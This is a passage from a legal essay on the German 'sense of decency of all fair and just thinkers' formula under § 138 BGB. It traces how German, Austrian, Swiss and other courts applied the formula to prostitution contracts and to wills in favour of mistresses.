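Critics complained that Simitis had removed ethics from the formula. Larenz proposed a compromise in which judges use both prevailing morality and the principles of the legal order, but the legal principles take precedence when the two conflict. Kischko bases this precedence on Article 20(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which binds judges to law and justice and so lets them rely on prevailing morality only where it does not contradict the values of the legal order. He reports that most scholars today accept both sources.

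However, the values Kischko lists come from many parts of the legal order: German basic rights, European fundamental rights and freedoms, human rights, European Union legislation and ordinary statutes. Many of these conflict. For example, the legal order protects freedom of contract but also protects people from some contracts, and a judge has to decide which matters more in the case before her. She needs a general clause only when no statute has already settled that question.

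This reading also protects people only as well as the values of the legal order do. A German judge who looked for those values in 1936 would have found National Socialist ones. And it makes the formula's wording unnecessary, since a judge can compare a contract with the constitution without asking about anyone's sense of decency.

### An empty phrase

Haberstumpf asked whether the formula contributes anything to the court's reasoning. German judges are supposed to justify a decision by deducing it from a statute. With the formula inserted, the deduction under § 138 is: a transaction that offends the sense of decency of all fair and just thinkers is void; this transaction offends it; therefore this transaction is void. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on the second premise, so someone has to be able to check whether that premise is true.

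He set two conditions for this. The formula must have descriptive meaning, so that everyone who knows the language, and is neither malicious nor feeble-minded, would apply it to the same things after examining the facts. The legislature must also have fixed that meaning before a court applies the formula. He argues that even moral words can meet the first condition when people share criteria for using them. For example, someone who calls a car dealer a crook can justify it by pointing out that the man sells cars that have been in accidents and doesn't tell his customers.

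He then looked for a source of such criteria for the formula. The code does not define the formula, and the cases lawyers accepted as immoral around 1900 differ too much from later ones to supply a rule for both. He rejected the objective moral order for the reasons given above. Three possible standards remained: social norms, collective value judgements and the legal order as a whole.

Haberstumpf searched the first sixty volumes of the Federal Court of Justice's official civil reports for decisions on § 138, § 826 and the parallel clause in the unfair competition act, to see which of these readings the court used. Only 32 of the 88 judgments mentioned the formula, which he treats as weak evidence that the court could do without it. He then examined a selection of the judgments that discussed the formula for at least a few sentences, looking for the rule each decision rested on and where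 the judges had found it.

The 1953 case about security for loans was the first. A lender had taken security over a debtor's property in a way that might mislead other creditors. After its remark about honourable merchants, the court said nothing about what such merchants think. If their views had been decisive, Haberstumpf points out, it should have sent the case back to the lower court to establish them. Instead it discussed earlier decisions and set out four situations in which a security agreement is void:

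- The parties expected that other creditors would probably suffer a loss, and accepted this.
- They were grossly negligent in failing to see it.
- The lender only wanted to delay the debtor's collapse, in the hope of gaining an advantage for himself.
- The parties wanted to rescue the debtor but did not check carefully whether the rescue could succeed.

Haberstumpf traces the first and third rules to the legal order. The first comes from a statute that lets creditors challenge transactions intended to harm them, and the third from the insolvency law principle that creditors share equally when there is not enough for everyone. The second and fourth presuppose a duty to investigate the debtor's position, and he could not find a convincing source for that duty in the law or in the opinions of bankers, their customers or the public.

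Another decision concerned a sales scheme in which buyers could pay off the price by recruiting new customers. The court's stated standard was the sense of decency of the reasonable average trader, a variant of the formula it used in competition cases. But it condemned the scheme for exceeding limits set by earlier judgments, without considering what traders thought of it.

Over the whole selection, Haberstumpf found that the court drew on all three standards. The standards differ, and none can be derived from another. Each is also ambiguous, vague and incomplete, so judges almost always have to choose and refine. The formula could still have had a fixed meaning if the court had ranked the standards, for example by applying Larenz's rule that legal principles take precedence, but Haberstumpf found no consistent ranking. He concluded that the formula is a *Leerformel*, an empty formula, with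 which a judge can justify almost anything or almost nothing.

His evidence is limited to published reasons, and judges may know what merchants think without writing it down, although the parties cannot contest a view that the judge does not disclose. His method also left open the origin of two of the four rules in the 1953 case. But in both decisions, the reasons the court gave plainly do not match the standard it announced. Some scholars have since made the lack of ranking into a method. According to Kischko, they treat the criteria of immorality as a "movable system" in which the combined weight of all the factors decides, whatever their rank.

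In Haberstumpf's account, judges select the standard by their sense of justice. They adopt the one they expect to produce the most just results, and they trace it back to propositions that they accept themselves and believe other members of the legal community could accept. He did not conclude that the clauses are useless or the decisions arbitrary.

Haberstumpf thought this respectable, provided that judges treat their value judgements as hypotheses. He took the idea from the philosopher Eike von Savigny, who compared the sense of justice in law with observation in science. Just as a scientist gives up a hypothesis that observations contradict, a judge should revise a general value judgement that leads to results that strike her as unjust. Haberstumpf proposed testing a hypothesis by comparing it with its alternatives, applying it to real and imagined cases, and examining its social consequences.

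One hypothesis might be that a security agreement is void if the lender was grossly negligent about the danger to other creditors. A court could compare this with a narrower rule that requires intention. It could imagine a lender who barely looks at the accounts while hurrying to save a firm with hundreds of employees, and ask whether he deserves to lose his security. It could also ask whether banks would stop lending to firms in difficulty under the broader rule.

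These tests would make a judge's reasoning easier to criticise, but the comparison with science is weaker than it looks. Two people who read the same thermometer normally agree. Haberstumpf admits that the sense of justice is much less able to produce such agreement, and that it changes over time and varies with social class. His remedy is for judges to reflect on their own prejudices. But judges who share a prejudice will also find its results just, so Weinkauff could have applied all three tests to the rule on engaged couples and kept it.

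### Teubner's three functions

Teubner distinguished three functions of the good-morals clauses in relation to social norms: receiving them, transforming them and delegating the decision to the judge. He did not look for a single thing to which the formula refers. The three functions differ in how much society has already settled before a case reaches court.

A court receives a norm when it enforces a rule that a group already follows. If auctioneers expect one another not to plant false bidders and shun those who do, the judge only has to establish that fact. When people share a general disapproval but no definite rule, the judge has to transform that disapproval into a rule. Many people may dislike salesmen who exploit loneliness, for example, but this does not determine how much pressure makes a contract void. When opinion is absent or hopelessly divided, the clause delegates the decision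 to the judge, who makes a rule much as a legislature would.

The proof a judge needs depends on how she uses the clause. For reception, evidence about behaviour and expectations is enough. If she transforms an opinion into a rule, she needs evidence that people hold the opinion and reasons for the particular rule she bases on it. If she decides under delegated power, she needs only reasons, and she is doing critical morality or legal policy even if she calls it something else. Kischko reports Teubner's view that the clauses moved towards delegation during the twentieth century, from rules for applying law to powers for making it.

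The three functions explain why majority opinion can look like the obvious standard in one case and irrelevant in the next. They do not settle how much agreement a judge needs before she may claim to be receiving a norm, and under the formula she can make that claim in every case. In 1953 the Federal Court of Justice wrote as if it were adopting the morality of honourable merchants, but at least two of its four rules came from the law on creditors.

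## Prostitution contracts

Selling sex was never in itself a crime in the Federal Republic of Germany. Yet the civil courts treated contracts between prostitutes and their clients as void under § 138 BGB until parliament changed the law in 2002, and the Federal Court of Justice justified this with the decency formula. Austrian and Swiss courts have since abandoned the same position, on different grounds.

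### The rulings of 1965 and 1976

In 1965 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for most disputes with public authorities, equated prostitution with the activity of a professional criminal and held that the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation protected neither. *Chronik von Kassandra e.V*, the history of a self-help association that prostitutes in Nuremberg founded in 1987, traces the official view that prostitution harms the community to this ruling (BVerwGE 22, 286). The legislature had left the sale of sex legal, so the comparison with people who live by breaking the law was the court's own moral judgement or its estimate of other people's.

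The Federal Court of Justice gave fuller reasons on 6 July 1976 (BGHZ 67, 119), when an injured prostitute claimed her lost earnings. The Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) summarised them in *TE OGH 1981/5/12 2Ob62/81* (1981). An injured person can normally recover lost income whether or not the work was useful to the economy. The German court made an exception for income that people would have to disapprove of by generally valid standards, because earning it broke either a statute or the decency formula. It acknowledged that large parts of the population had changed their attitude to sexual questions, but held that public opinion still regarded prostitution as immoral at its core. It added that politicians and administrators also agreed on its negative character.

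The court also pointed out that prostitution often exploits clients who are reckless, inexperienced, drunk or driven by their urges. It further held that a prostitute degrades her own person, and that society must defend a person's dignity regardless of what that person wants. A critic in the feminist law journal *Streit* (1985) objected that the judges had apparently not considered whether the right to develop one's personality freely might apply to prostitutes too.

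These reasons are independent. A person can accept sex before marriage and still condemn prostitution, so the court's claim about public opinion may well have been true in 1976. But if nobody can waive her dignity, the contract would remain void even if everyone approved of it. The ruling therefore left open what should happen if opinion changed.

The judges allowed the claim but limited the woman's damages to an income that any healthy person could earn in simple circumstances. They thought that dismissing the claim entirely would give the person who had caused the injury an undeserved advantage, possibly at public expense, since a woman without income might need state support. The court chose the limit as a compromise and did not derive it from the decency formula or a statute.

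The Austrian case shows how much such a limit could cost a claimant. A registered prostitute who earned 2,500 schillings net a night hurt her foot in a road accident in 1978 and could not work for four weeks. The insurer relied on the German ruling to argue that she could claim at most 10,000 schillings, but the Oberster Gerichtshof upheld an award of 60,000. It reasoned that she had earned her income lawfully and did not have to return it, so the law protected it like any other income. The court also held that public disapproval of prostitutes was no reason to spare the person who had injured her.

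### Who bore the cost

If a prostitute had sex with a client before he paid, no court would enforce her claim to the money. She could protect herself by taking cash in advance, but she had no protection if the client stopped a cheque or lied about having the money. According to Kassandra e.V., prostitutes also could not get health insurance under their real occupation, and an insurer that discovered it might refuse to pay. The association says they could not recover lost earnings either, but this overstates the position after 1976, since the court allowed part of the claim.

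Others who made money from the trade were in a better position. In *BGH NJW 1970, 1179* (1970), the Federal Court of Justice heard a dispute between a mother and daughter over the income from a house they let to prostitutes. It held that leases to prostitutes were valid as long as the landlord did not exploit the tenants through the rent or special terms, and did not recruit them for prostitution or encourage them to continue. The court based its argument on criminal law, which exempted merely providing rooms from punishment to keep prostitutes off the streets and out of places nobody could supervise. Landlords would be less willing to provide rooms if they could not enforce the leases.

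As a result, a landlord could sue a prostitute for rent, but she could not sue her clients for the fees she needed to pay it. She also had to pay tax on her income. In *Geförderte Umschulung für Prostituierte* (1991), the Berlin Social Court (Sozialgericht Berlin) counted a woman's years as a prostitute as occupational activity when she applied for retraining support, though the judgment was not final.

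The good-morals clause could also protect a prostitute. The Amtsgericht Hamburg (1986) refused to make a prostitute pay outstanding rent because the amount was strikingly out of proportion to the value of the room and exploited her economically. The court also used the decency formula, but it objected to the landlord's conduct, whereas the 1976 ruling condemned the prostitute's own trade and left her worse off.

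Under the Restaurants Act, no one who promoted immorality could hold a licence for a bar or restaurant. *Sittenwidrigkeit der nackten Bürgerin*, a case note from the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, describes a woman who ran a bar called Café Pssst and let rooms at the back to prostitutes, who decided for themselves whether, when and how they worked. Officials tolerated a brothel attached to a bar if the two had separate operators on paper. They advised her to find a front man for the brothel, and revoked her licence when she refused. A Berlin administrative court restored the licence in 2000, after an inquiry into what society thought of prostitution.

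The criminal courts similarly discouraged brothel operators from improving working conditions. Kassandra e.V. reports that in 1987 the Federal Court of Justice treated good working conditions in a brothel as criminal promotion of prostitution, reasoning that they could entangle women in the trade.

### How the 2002 Act works

The Prostitution Act (*Prostitutionsgesetz*) came into force on 1 January 2002. Under the first sentence of § 1, an agreement made beforehand to pay for sexual acts creates a legally effective claim once someone has performed them.

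Suppose a woman and a client agree on sex for 200 euros. Neither can sue the other yet, whereas in an ordinary sale both sides have claims as soon as they agree. She may change her mind for any reason, and no court will order her to go through with it or pay damages for refusing. She can sue for the 200 euros once she has performed the act. If she does not perform it, he can at most ask for the return of any money he has already paid.

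The Act also entitles a woman who keeps herself available for an agreed period, especially as an employee, to her pay even if no client comes. § 2 prevents her from transferring her claim to anyone else, so that a pimp cannot collect it in his own name. It also allows the client to argue only that she did not perform, that he has already paid or that the claim is too old, but not that she performed badly.

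In a fraud case, the Bundesgerichtshof (2016) held that the sexual acts a prostitute has performed under such an agreement, and her resulting claim to the fee, count as property that criminal law protects. A client who deceives her about his intention to pay can therefore be guilty of fraud.

### Did the Act abolish the immorality?

The Act does not mention good morals or § 138. Doering (2020) treats the matter as settled, writing in *Sexarbeit in Deutschland*, an editorial in a journal of sex research, that prostitution ceased to be immoral in the legal sense in 2002. This conclusion is natural if one thinks a legislature would not create an enforceable claim out of a bargain it considered an offence against decency.

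Other lawyers have argued that parliament removed only one consequence of the immorality. An ordinary valid contract would bind both parties from the moment they agreed, but the Act gives only one party a claim, and only after the service has been provided. On this view, § 1 is an exception to § 138, which would be unnecessary if § 138 no longer applied to these contracts.

But the client's lack of a claim can be explained another way. A legally enforceable duty to have sex would violate the woman's sexual self-determination, however respectable the public considered her work. A legislature that wanted to protect her freedom to refuse would also have made § 1 one-sided, so its one-sidedness does not show that the legislature still disapproved of the contract.

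The later civil rulings also support the wider reading. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice, deciding whether newspapers could print prostitutes' advertisements, observed that the legislature had passed the Act because large parts of the population no longer regarded prostitution as immoral in every case. The court thus followed the legislature and treated the Act as evidence of public opinion. A vote in parliament is better evidence than a judge's impression, but it is indirect, because a majority may pass a law to protect women in a trade that its voters still condemn.

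In 1998 the court held that contracts for telephone sex were immoral. In November 2001, shortly before the Act came into force, it allowed a telephone company to charge for such calls because providing a line was morally neutral, and left open whether the conversations were immoral. In November 2007 it ruled that, since the Act, nobody could refuse to pay for telephone sex on the ground that it was immoral. The claimants are often companies that arrange or market the calls, which the Act was not designed to protect. The court could hardly have reached this result if the Act had merely given prostitutes an exceptional claim.

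Administrative judges drew a similar conclusion in 2009. The Local's *Berlin court refuses to ban brothel near posh neighbourhood* reports that the city's administrative court declined to close a discreet brothel near the Kurfürstendamm, a smart shopping street. The judges refused to decide on moral or social grounds because the law authorising prostitution was not based on them.

### Austria's two answers

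Austrian judges changed their minds without a statute like the German one. In the Oberster Gerichtshof's *TE OGH 1989/6/28 3Ob516/89* (1989), two registered prostitutes and the company that ran a sauna sued a man who had stayed there from 2 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. He had signed nine cheques totalling 212,700 schillings and then stopped them. The trial court found that he had not been drunk and had always known the prices in advance.

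The Supreme Court held that the women's contracts and the hire of the sauna offended good morals. The women, who had claimed 70,000 schillings each, received nothing. The company lost its 17,000 for the sauna but kept its award of 55,700 for drinks and expenses, because the client had not argued in the trial court that the contracts for drinks were immoral too.

The court relied on what it took to be the values of the law. It expressly left open whether it had to consider accepted moral norms and whether those norms condemned paid sex. It pointed to several provisions that protect people from exploitation, and to the rule that courts will not enforce a winner's claim on a bet, even where betting is allowed. It also reasoned that prostitution commercialised sex, impaired the protection of the person and endangered marriage, since it often led to adultery, which was still a criminal offence.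 The court rejected an argument from current moral attitudes, saying they were not the test in Austrian law.

In 2012 Austria's Supreme Court overruled itself. A waiter at a nightclub with a brothel in Villach had let a regular customer run up debts and had paid the club out of his own pocket. He sued the customer for 11,998 euros, including 6,170 for the services of the women who worked there. The customer replied that any claim to payment for sexual acts was immoral.

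The Oberster Gerichtshof (2012) held that moral views matter only in so far as the legal order expresses them, and then examined whom voidness protected. The woman's dignity required that she could withdraw her consent at any time, which the German model already ensured. Depriving her of payment would weaken her position and make it easier to exploit her. The client needed no special protection either, because the code's usury rule already covered cases in which someone exploited his recklessness or drunkenness. The court sent the dispute about the 6,170 euros back for a new hearing.

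The worry about exploitation was much older than the ruling. Spitzer (2012), in *Der Prostitutionsvertrag nach 3 Ob 45/12 g*, points out that the Austrian jurist Franz Gschnitzer questioned the prevailing view as early as 1934. He feared that denying such agreements legal protection would add immoral exploitation to an immoral trade.

The Austrian judges looked for the standard in the law in both rulings but reached opposite results. The law had changed a little in between, since Austria abolished the offence of adultery in the 1990s, but the rule against usury and the rule on bets already existed in 1989. The biggest change was in the court's assessment of how voiding a contract affects the people concerned, and the later ruling has the better argument on this point. The client in the sauna case was sober and knew the prices, so the exploitation the court warned of had not occurred, while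 the two women bore nearly all of the loss.

Changing opinion played some part in the Austrian cases on telephone sex. In the first, the court mentioned changing moral views, but also stressed that the worker had no physical contact with the caller and only gave a vocal performance. In a later case, it held the contracts valid because a contract that people consider immoral is not necessarily void under the code.

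### Switzerland and the European Court of Justice

The Swiss Federal Court addressed the question in a fraud case, *BGE 147 IV 73* (2021). A man using a false name promised a woman 2,000 francs for a night in a hotel. He assured her that he had the money with him and slept with her twice. After she fell asleep, he deleted their messages from her phone, took 41 francs from her purse and left.

Fraud requires a financial loss. Christen (2021) reports that the defence argued there could be no fraud because the agreement was immoral. The Kantonsgericht St.Gallen had held in *Entscheid Kantonsgericht, 09.01.2020* (2020) that an agreement on paid sex was no longer immoral, and the Federal Court dismissed the defendant's appeal. If the defence had succeeded, a client could have obtained sex by lying about payment without committing fraud.

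Christen quotes a description of prostitution as a "socially customary and permitted activity". "Permitted" refers to the law and "socially customary" to what people do. Neither term means that most Swiss people approve, since a society can permit and practise something that it condemns. The court found that there was no longer sufficient reason to deny the woman the law's protection. In terms of Teubner's functions, it did not receive a social norm in favour of prostitution.

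The European Court of Justice faced the same objection in *Jany* (2001). Polish and Czech women who worked as window prostitutes in Amsterdam wanted to stay in the Netherlands as self-employed persons under their countries' agreements with the European Community. The court held that prostitution is an economic activity, and that a woman is self-employed if she works outside any relationship of subordination, on her own responsibility and for pay that she receives directly and in full. It declined to substitute its own view of whether prostitution is immoral for that of the legislature in a member state that allows it. Of all these courts, it deferred most openly to the legislature. Its answer would have helped the German judges of 1976 less, because their legislature had allowed prostitution without deciding whether the contracts were valid.

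### Exploitation and autonomy

Those who want the law to disapprove of prostitution today argue that a woman's agreement is often poor evidence of her freedom; they rarely appeal to sexual propriety. In *Schritt aus der Abhängigkeit*, Frederking and Friedrichs (1985) describe a woman they call Rita, who worked as a prostitute in Hamburg and had become dependent on drugs to bear the work. She had decided to leave prostitution when she fell in love with a man who turned out to be a pimp. He promised her a future together and suggested that she return to work to pay for it, and she agreed without much hesitation. He took everything she earned and beat her when it was too little. She fled to a women's shelter several times and went back to him.

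Anyone watching Rita agree on a price with a client would have seen an adult making a bargain. Even the court that convicted her pimp counted it in his favour that she had already been a prostitute and had been an easy victim. Two other women testified on his behalf that giving him their money was their private affair. If dependence can look so much like choice, the law may have good reason to treat selling sex differently from selling a haircut. Poverty or addiction can create a similar dependence without a pimp.

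This argument is stronger against the people who profit from a prostitute than against her claim to her fee. Rita's pimp took cash, and would have done so whether or not a court would have enforced her contracts. Treating them as void would only have allowed clients to cheat her as well. The Hamburg lease ruling shows that a court can apply the same clause against the exploiter. One could also distinguish prostitutes' claims from those of brothels, as in Villach, where a ruling for the waiter would have secured the club's income.

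The autonomy argument begins with the woman's authority over her own body. The Berlin court that restored the licence of Café Pssst held that anyone who insists on protecting prostitutes' dignity against their will violates the freedom that dignity protects, and entrenches their legal and social disadvantage. Kassandra e.V. similarly complains that the courts assumed prostitutes could not recognise their own dignity. A woman who has compared her options and prefers this work gains nothing if judges refuse to enforce her contracts, because her other options are no better than before.

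Some defenders of autonomy want to go beyond the 2002 Act. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung der Rechtsverhältnisse in der Prostitution* (2014), a draft bill by the sex workers' rights group Doña Carmen, would have added sexual services to the BGB's general provision on service contracts. But autonomy does not require the law to treat prostitution contracts exactly like other contracts. A woman who can refuse at any moment has more control over her body than one who owes damages for refusing, so an advocate of autonomy can also defend the one-sided structure of § 1.

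But respect for choice presupposes that there is a choice. The right to refuse each client helps little if someone else decides that a woman must work, or if she cannot pay her rent without the next client. The two sides therefore disagree partly about facts, such as how many prostitutes resemble Rita, and whether legal recognition makes it easier for them to leave or for others to exploit them. They also disagree about how many free choices the law may restrict to prevent unfree ones. Neither a survey of public opinion nor the decency formula answers these questions.

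### The debate about banning the purchase of sex

German law has become stricter since 2002. In 2016 parliament made it a crime to knowingly buy sex from a victim of forced prostitution. The Prostitutes Protection Act (*Prostituiertenschutzgesetz*), in force since July 2017, requires prostitutes to register and attend health counselling, clients to use condoms, and brothels to apply for a licence. Criminologists from Lower Saxony evaluated the Act for the federal government. Their report, published in 2025, found strengths and weaknesses and proposed improvements rather than abolition.

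Many politicians want to go further and adopt Sweden's 1999 approach, which punishes the client but not the prostitute. The conservative CDU/CSU parliamentary group called for such a law in 2023. In November 2025 Julia Klöckner, the president of the Bundestag, renewed the demand, and the health minister, Nina Warken, supported her. At the start of 2026, the 2002 Act was still in force, and buying sex from an adult who had not been coerced was generally legal.

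The campaign shows that opinion need not keep moving towards acceptance, although politicians' demands are weak evidence of what most people think. Its moral view also differs from that of 1976, when the Federal Court of Justice condemned the prostitute's trade and regarded the client as someone who might need protection, whereas the Swedish model treats the client as the wrongdoer. Renzikowski, a criminal lawyer in Halle, notes that how far criminal law deals with prostitution depends on the ethical assessment of paid sex, which remains in dispute.

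A ban would reopen the question of whether the contract is valid, because § 134 BGB makes a prohibited transaction void unless the prohibition implies otherwise. If parliament punished only the client, it would have to make clear whether the woman could still sue him for her fee. Otherwise a law meant to protect her might leave her unable to claim it, as she was before 2002.

§ 1 binds judges, so without new legislation they could not take away a prostitute's claim, even if they thought that all fair and just people had turned against prostitution. Contracts outside § 1, such as those between a brothel and its clients, are less secure. If the Act removed only one consequence of prostitution's immorality, a court that detected a change in public opinion could declare those contracts void again.

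## Wills in favour of a mistress

On 1 January 1914 a married man wrote to a woman he called his dear friend. He told her that he had instructed his son to pay her 20,000 marks a year for life, and thanked her for her friendship and selflessness. The letter was legally a will. His heirs refused to pay, arguing that the two had had an illicit relationship and that the gift therefore offended good morals. The Reichsgericht agreed with them in a decision published in 1927.

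*Testierfreiheit und Werteordnung* (Humm 2022) begins its comparison of mistress wills in Germany, England and South Africa with this letter. Unlike a prostitute's open agreement with a client, the letter did not mention sex, so the judges had to decide why the man had made the gift before they could find an immoral exchange in it.

### What the family receives in any case

Under the BGB, people may leave their property to anyone they like, but if a testator disinherits his spouse, descendants or parents, § 2303 gives them a compulsory share. This is a claim against the heir for money equal to half the value of what they would have inherited without a will. They can claim it regardless of need, and the testator can take it away only on narrow grounds.

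Suppose a man leaves his entire estate of 400,000 marks to his lover, and his wife and children would have inherited it if he had made no will. If the will stands, they can demand 200,000 marks from her, leaving aside any claims from matrimonial property. If a court voids the will, they inherit the full 400,000. Because the family would receive half the estate anyway, a court that voids the will is not saving them from destitution.

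The drafters of the code had considered this situation and decided against making close relatives heirs regardless of the will. The second commission thought that ordinary people cared little about the status of heir as such. Georg Ruß, an early critic of the mistress-will rulings, concluded that if the legislature had wanted a wife to have more than the compulsory share, it would have had to say so clearly.

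### Reward or gratitude

Courts assessed the overall character of a will in favour of a mistress mainly by looking at the testator's motive. A gift was void if he wanted to reward her for sex or encourage her to continue. It was valid if he was grateful for her help in his home or business, wanted to provide for her, or wished to make amends for a wrong he had done her.

The distinction was older than the code. In 1891 the jurist Josef Kohler drew it for promises that a man made to his mistress during his lifetime, and warned against assuming that the improper side of the relationship was always decisive. Nineteenth-century courts were fairly lenient about wills. A testator's brothers and sisters could contest his will if he had preferred a disreputable person to them, but judges mostly refused to count a mistress as disreputable. A Munich court held in 1868 that living together unmarried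 did not make someone disreputable by the views of the time. In 1894 a court in Celle held the same of a married testator's continuing adultery. A testator's children could contest his will whoever the heir was.

Under the BGB, the outcome depended largely on whether the testator was married. Courts readily inferred from a married man's affair that he had made the gift for sex, but they could be sympathetic to a single man. In 1932 the Reichsgericht upheld a bachelor's gift as an expression of gratitude for a shared life, and added that he had no moral duty to provide for distant relatives.

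Yet any man, married or not, might leave money to his lover out of gratitude or as payment for sex, so if the courts had really been looking for the motive, marriage should have made much less difference. Humm concludes that the test enforced convictions about sexual morality, the protection of marriage and the family's right to a man's property. In 1911, for example, the Reichsgericht called it an insult to the family's honour to limit a wife to the compulsory share, although the code set that share. Alexis Baumann objected in 1932 that he could not see why a gift to any friend should be valid but not one to a concubine.

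A few decisions were more lenient. In 1910 the Reichsgericht accepted that a married man might simply have wanted to secure the future of the mistress with whom he had children. It said the gift would be immoral only if it left his wife and legitimate children in need or treated them outrageously.

In 1928 the court ruled on the will of a dentist who had made his wife and daughters his heirs. He had also left a legacy to his assistant, who was his lover, and divided his practice equally between her and his younger daughter. The court upheld the legacy because his gratitude was partly for her work. It struck down the assistant's half of the practice because the daughter would have had to work alongside a woman who had helped to destroy the family's peace. Here the court considered the will's effect on the daughter as well as the father's motives.

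The National Socialists gave even more weight to a will's effects. Their Testaments Act of 1938 voided a will in so far as it grossly offended the "healthy feeling of the people" by disregarding what a responsible testator owed to his family and the national community. The official explanation listed gifts to a mistress first, and also mentioned "Aryans" who passed over close relatives in favour of a Jewish heir. The Reichsgericht declared that personal intentions and motives were irrelevant to the new test. In 1942 it upheld a will in favour of a lover because the testator's wife, who had no children, could live on her compulsory share and a widow's pension. The Act put more pressure on testators in general, but it saved some wills that the motive test would have endangered.

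### Proving a decent motive

The Allies repealed the provision in 1946, and the courts went back to examining the testator's motive. In 1948 the Supreme Court for the British Zone reasoned that a man living with a woman outside marriage generally gave her presents for sex, even if she also kept house for him. It assumed the same motive for bequests, and the woman had to show otherwise.

The Federal Court of Justice adopted this approach, including in its ruling of 1956 (BGHZ 20, 71), which Haberstumpf later used as one of his test cases for whether the decency formula guides judges at all. In practice a case had three steps:

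1. The relatives proved that the testator and the beneficiary had had an affair.
2. The court presumed that he had made the gift because of sex.
3. The beneficiary had to prove that he had had another, respectable motive.

Critics objected that anyone who claims a transaction is void should have to prove the facts that make it void. The court replied that it had not reversed the burden of proof, because the relatives still had to prove the affair. But it did not answer the critics' objection to the inference it drew from the affair. The law professor Joachim Gernhuber called that inference a betrayal of psychological insight.

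The presumption mattered because the only person who knew the motive was dead. Whoever had to prove the motive would usually lose, and most of the women did. In one exception, in 1958, the court accepted that an unmarried, childless man had made his housekeeper his heir because of her thirty years of service. She still did not benefit from the will, because the court found that he had been too ill to make one.

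The strictest ruling came in 1968. An unmarried man had made his sister his heir and left 20,000 marks and various objects to a married woman who had looked after him and his household. She said that her marriage existed only on paper and that she and her husband had given each other their freedom. The court held that neither the state of her marriage nor her husband's consent could make the gift moral, because marriage was an institution without which a civilised state was unthinkable, and not the couple's private affair. It also held that human attachment and mutual understanding were not respectable motives in their own right.

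Newspapers and lawyers attacked the ruling. The following year the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a man with a wife and seven children who had made another woman, the mother of four of his sons, his sole heir. The lower court had found that he wanted to provide for her and had not acted from a sexual motive. Under the old test the will should have been valid, but the Federal Court of Justice voided half of it because it thought it embarrassing and humiliating for the wife and her children to have to ask his lover for their money.

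The family already had a claim to half the value of the estate, so the ruling added little to what they received. It mainly changed them from creditors to co-heirs. Friedrich Wilhelm Bosch, a family lawyer, complained that the court was creating the guaranteed right to inherit that the drafters of the code had rejected.

### The turn of 1970

The Kammergericht, Berlin's highest civil court, openly rejected the presumption and referred to the Federal Court of Justice the case of a man who had left everything to his lover and disinherited his wife and siblings. In 1970 (BGHZ 53, 369), the Federal Court of Justice emphasised testamentary freedom. It said that courts must respect a testator's wishes even if his motive deserves no particular respect, and that § 138 does not exist to punish immoral conduct.

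The court also held that the ordinary burden of proof applied. It reasoned that partners in a relationship that had lasted for years usually shared more than sex, so there was no basis for presuming a purely sexual motive. It claimed that this was consistent with its earlier judgments. The decision prompted Thielmann's study of immoral wills, *Sittenwidrige Verfügungen von Todes wegen* (1973). Thielmann observed that the court had abandoned the presumption without admitting it.

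The result was less liberal than the reasoning. The lover kept only the quarter of the estate that would otherwise have gone to the siblings. The court agreed with the lower courts that the will was void for the wife's statutory share of three quarters, because nobody had established respectable motives for passing her over. That reason is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that the motive need not deserve respect.

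In 1971 the court upheld a widow's will in favour of a married man twenty-five years younger than she was. In 1982 it added that § 138 applies to wills only in striking exceptional cases and does not entitle judges to correct a will to fit their own ideas of justice. That went further than the 1970 decision, because judges can no longer set a will aside merely because they think it unfair to the family.

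Regional appeal courts have since decided most of the cases. They still say that a will is immoral if the testator made it only to pay for sex, but the relatives must now prove this. In 2021, Humm knew of no recent case in which relatives had succeeded, even where the woman came from the red-light milieu. The courts have also stopped singling out homosexual relationships. In a decision published in 1995, the appeal court in Frankfurt upheld a will in favour of a testator's male partner. The Reichsgericht had taken a different view of such a gift in 1922.

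Today the courts ask mainly whether the relatives can support themselves, and sometimes whether the wife helped to build up the fortune. They have not ruled out that a will could be immoral because it leaves relatives in severe need. In principle, a test based on need is easier to defend than one that asks whether a dead man's motives were sexual. But voiding the will is a clumsy remedy for need, because the relatives would receive all or a large part of their statutory share however much help they needed.

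### Shared morals or German law?

The strict rulings may have expressed the sexual morality of their time, or they may have resulted from a peculiarity of German law. Humm's comparison helps to test both explanations, because English and South African judges dealt with similar families under different rules.

English judges shared much of this disapproval. In the nineteenth century they refused to enforce a man's promise to pay a woman if he made it to bring about or continue an illicit relationship. This rule is close to the German motive test, but the judges did not extend it to wills. In 1885 the judge Sir James Hannen told a jury that a young man might be caught "in the toils of a harlot" and make a will in her favour at his family's expense. Hannen said the jury could condemn the man for wanting this, but the law would intervene only if the woman had coerced him.

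At that time, English testators could disinherit their families completely. Since 1938 certain relatives have been able to ask a court for reasonable provision from the estate, and later reforms extended this right to other people whom the testator supported. The court decides case by case:

| Case | Family situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *In Re Joslin* (1941) | A man left a small estate to his partner and their two children. His wife had a modest income, whereas the partner had nothing. | The court refused the wife's claim. |
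| *In Re Thornley* (1969) | A man left his pub to his lover and a small annuity to his wife, who had helped to make the business profitable. | The wife received £234 a year. |
| *Malone v Harrison* (1979) | A rich man provided for his wife and one partner in his will, but not for another lover whom he had supported for twelve years. | The lover received £19,000. |

English judges sometimes spoke of moral obligations in these cases. In *Thornley* the obligation arose from sixteen years of marriage and the wife's work in the pub, and in *Joslin* the judge thought the man also had one towards his partner and their children. In *Malone* the court took the man's years of generosity to his lover as a reason to award her more of his money, whereas a German court of the 1950s would have asked her to prove that he had not been paying her for sex.

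South Africa is a harder test for the theory that judges void wills to protect families, because widows there had no claim on the estate until 1990. Humm found no case in which the courts used public policy or *boni mores* to fill that gap. In *Thirion v Die Meester* (2001), a judge said that the law respects a dead man's wishes even if he leaves a faithful wife destitute so that his favourite prostitute can live in luxury. The remark went further than the case required, because it was the parents of the deceased who were contesting his will in favour of his girlfriend.

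The small number of English and South African cases proves little by itself, because English litigation is expensive and a South African widow can claim maintenance from the person administering the estate without going to court. Judges can also enforce their disapproval indirectly, for example by finding that a testator was not of sound mind. In the leading English case on mental capacity, *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870), the court said that leaving one's property to strangers instead of close relatives violates the moral law. But Humm finds no systematic use of this method against wills in favour of a mistress. In 2006 an English judge described the duty in *Banks* as "a moral responsibility, which is nevertheless not translated into a requirement of the law".

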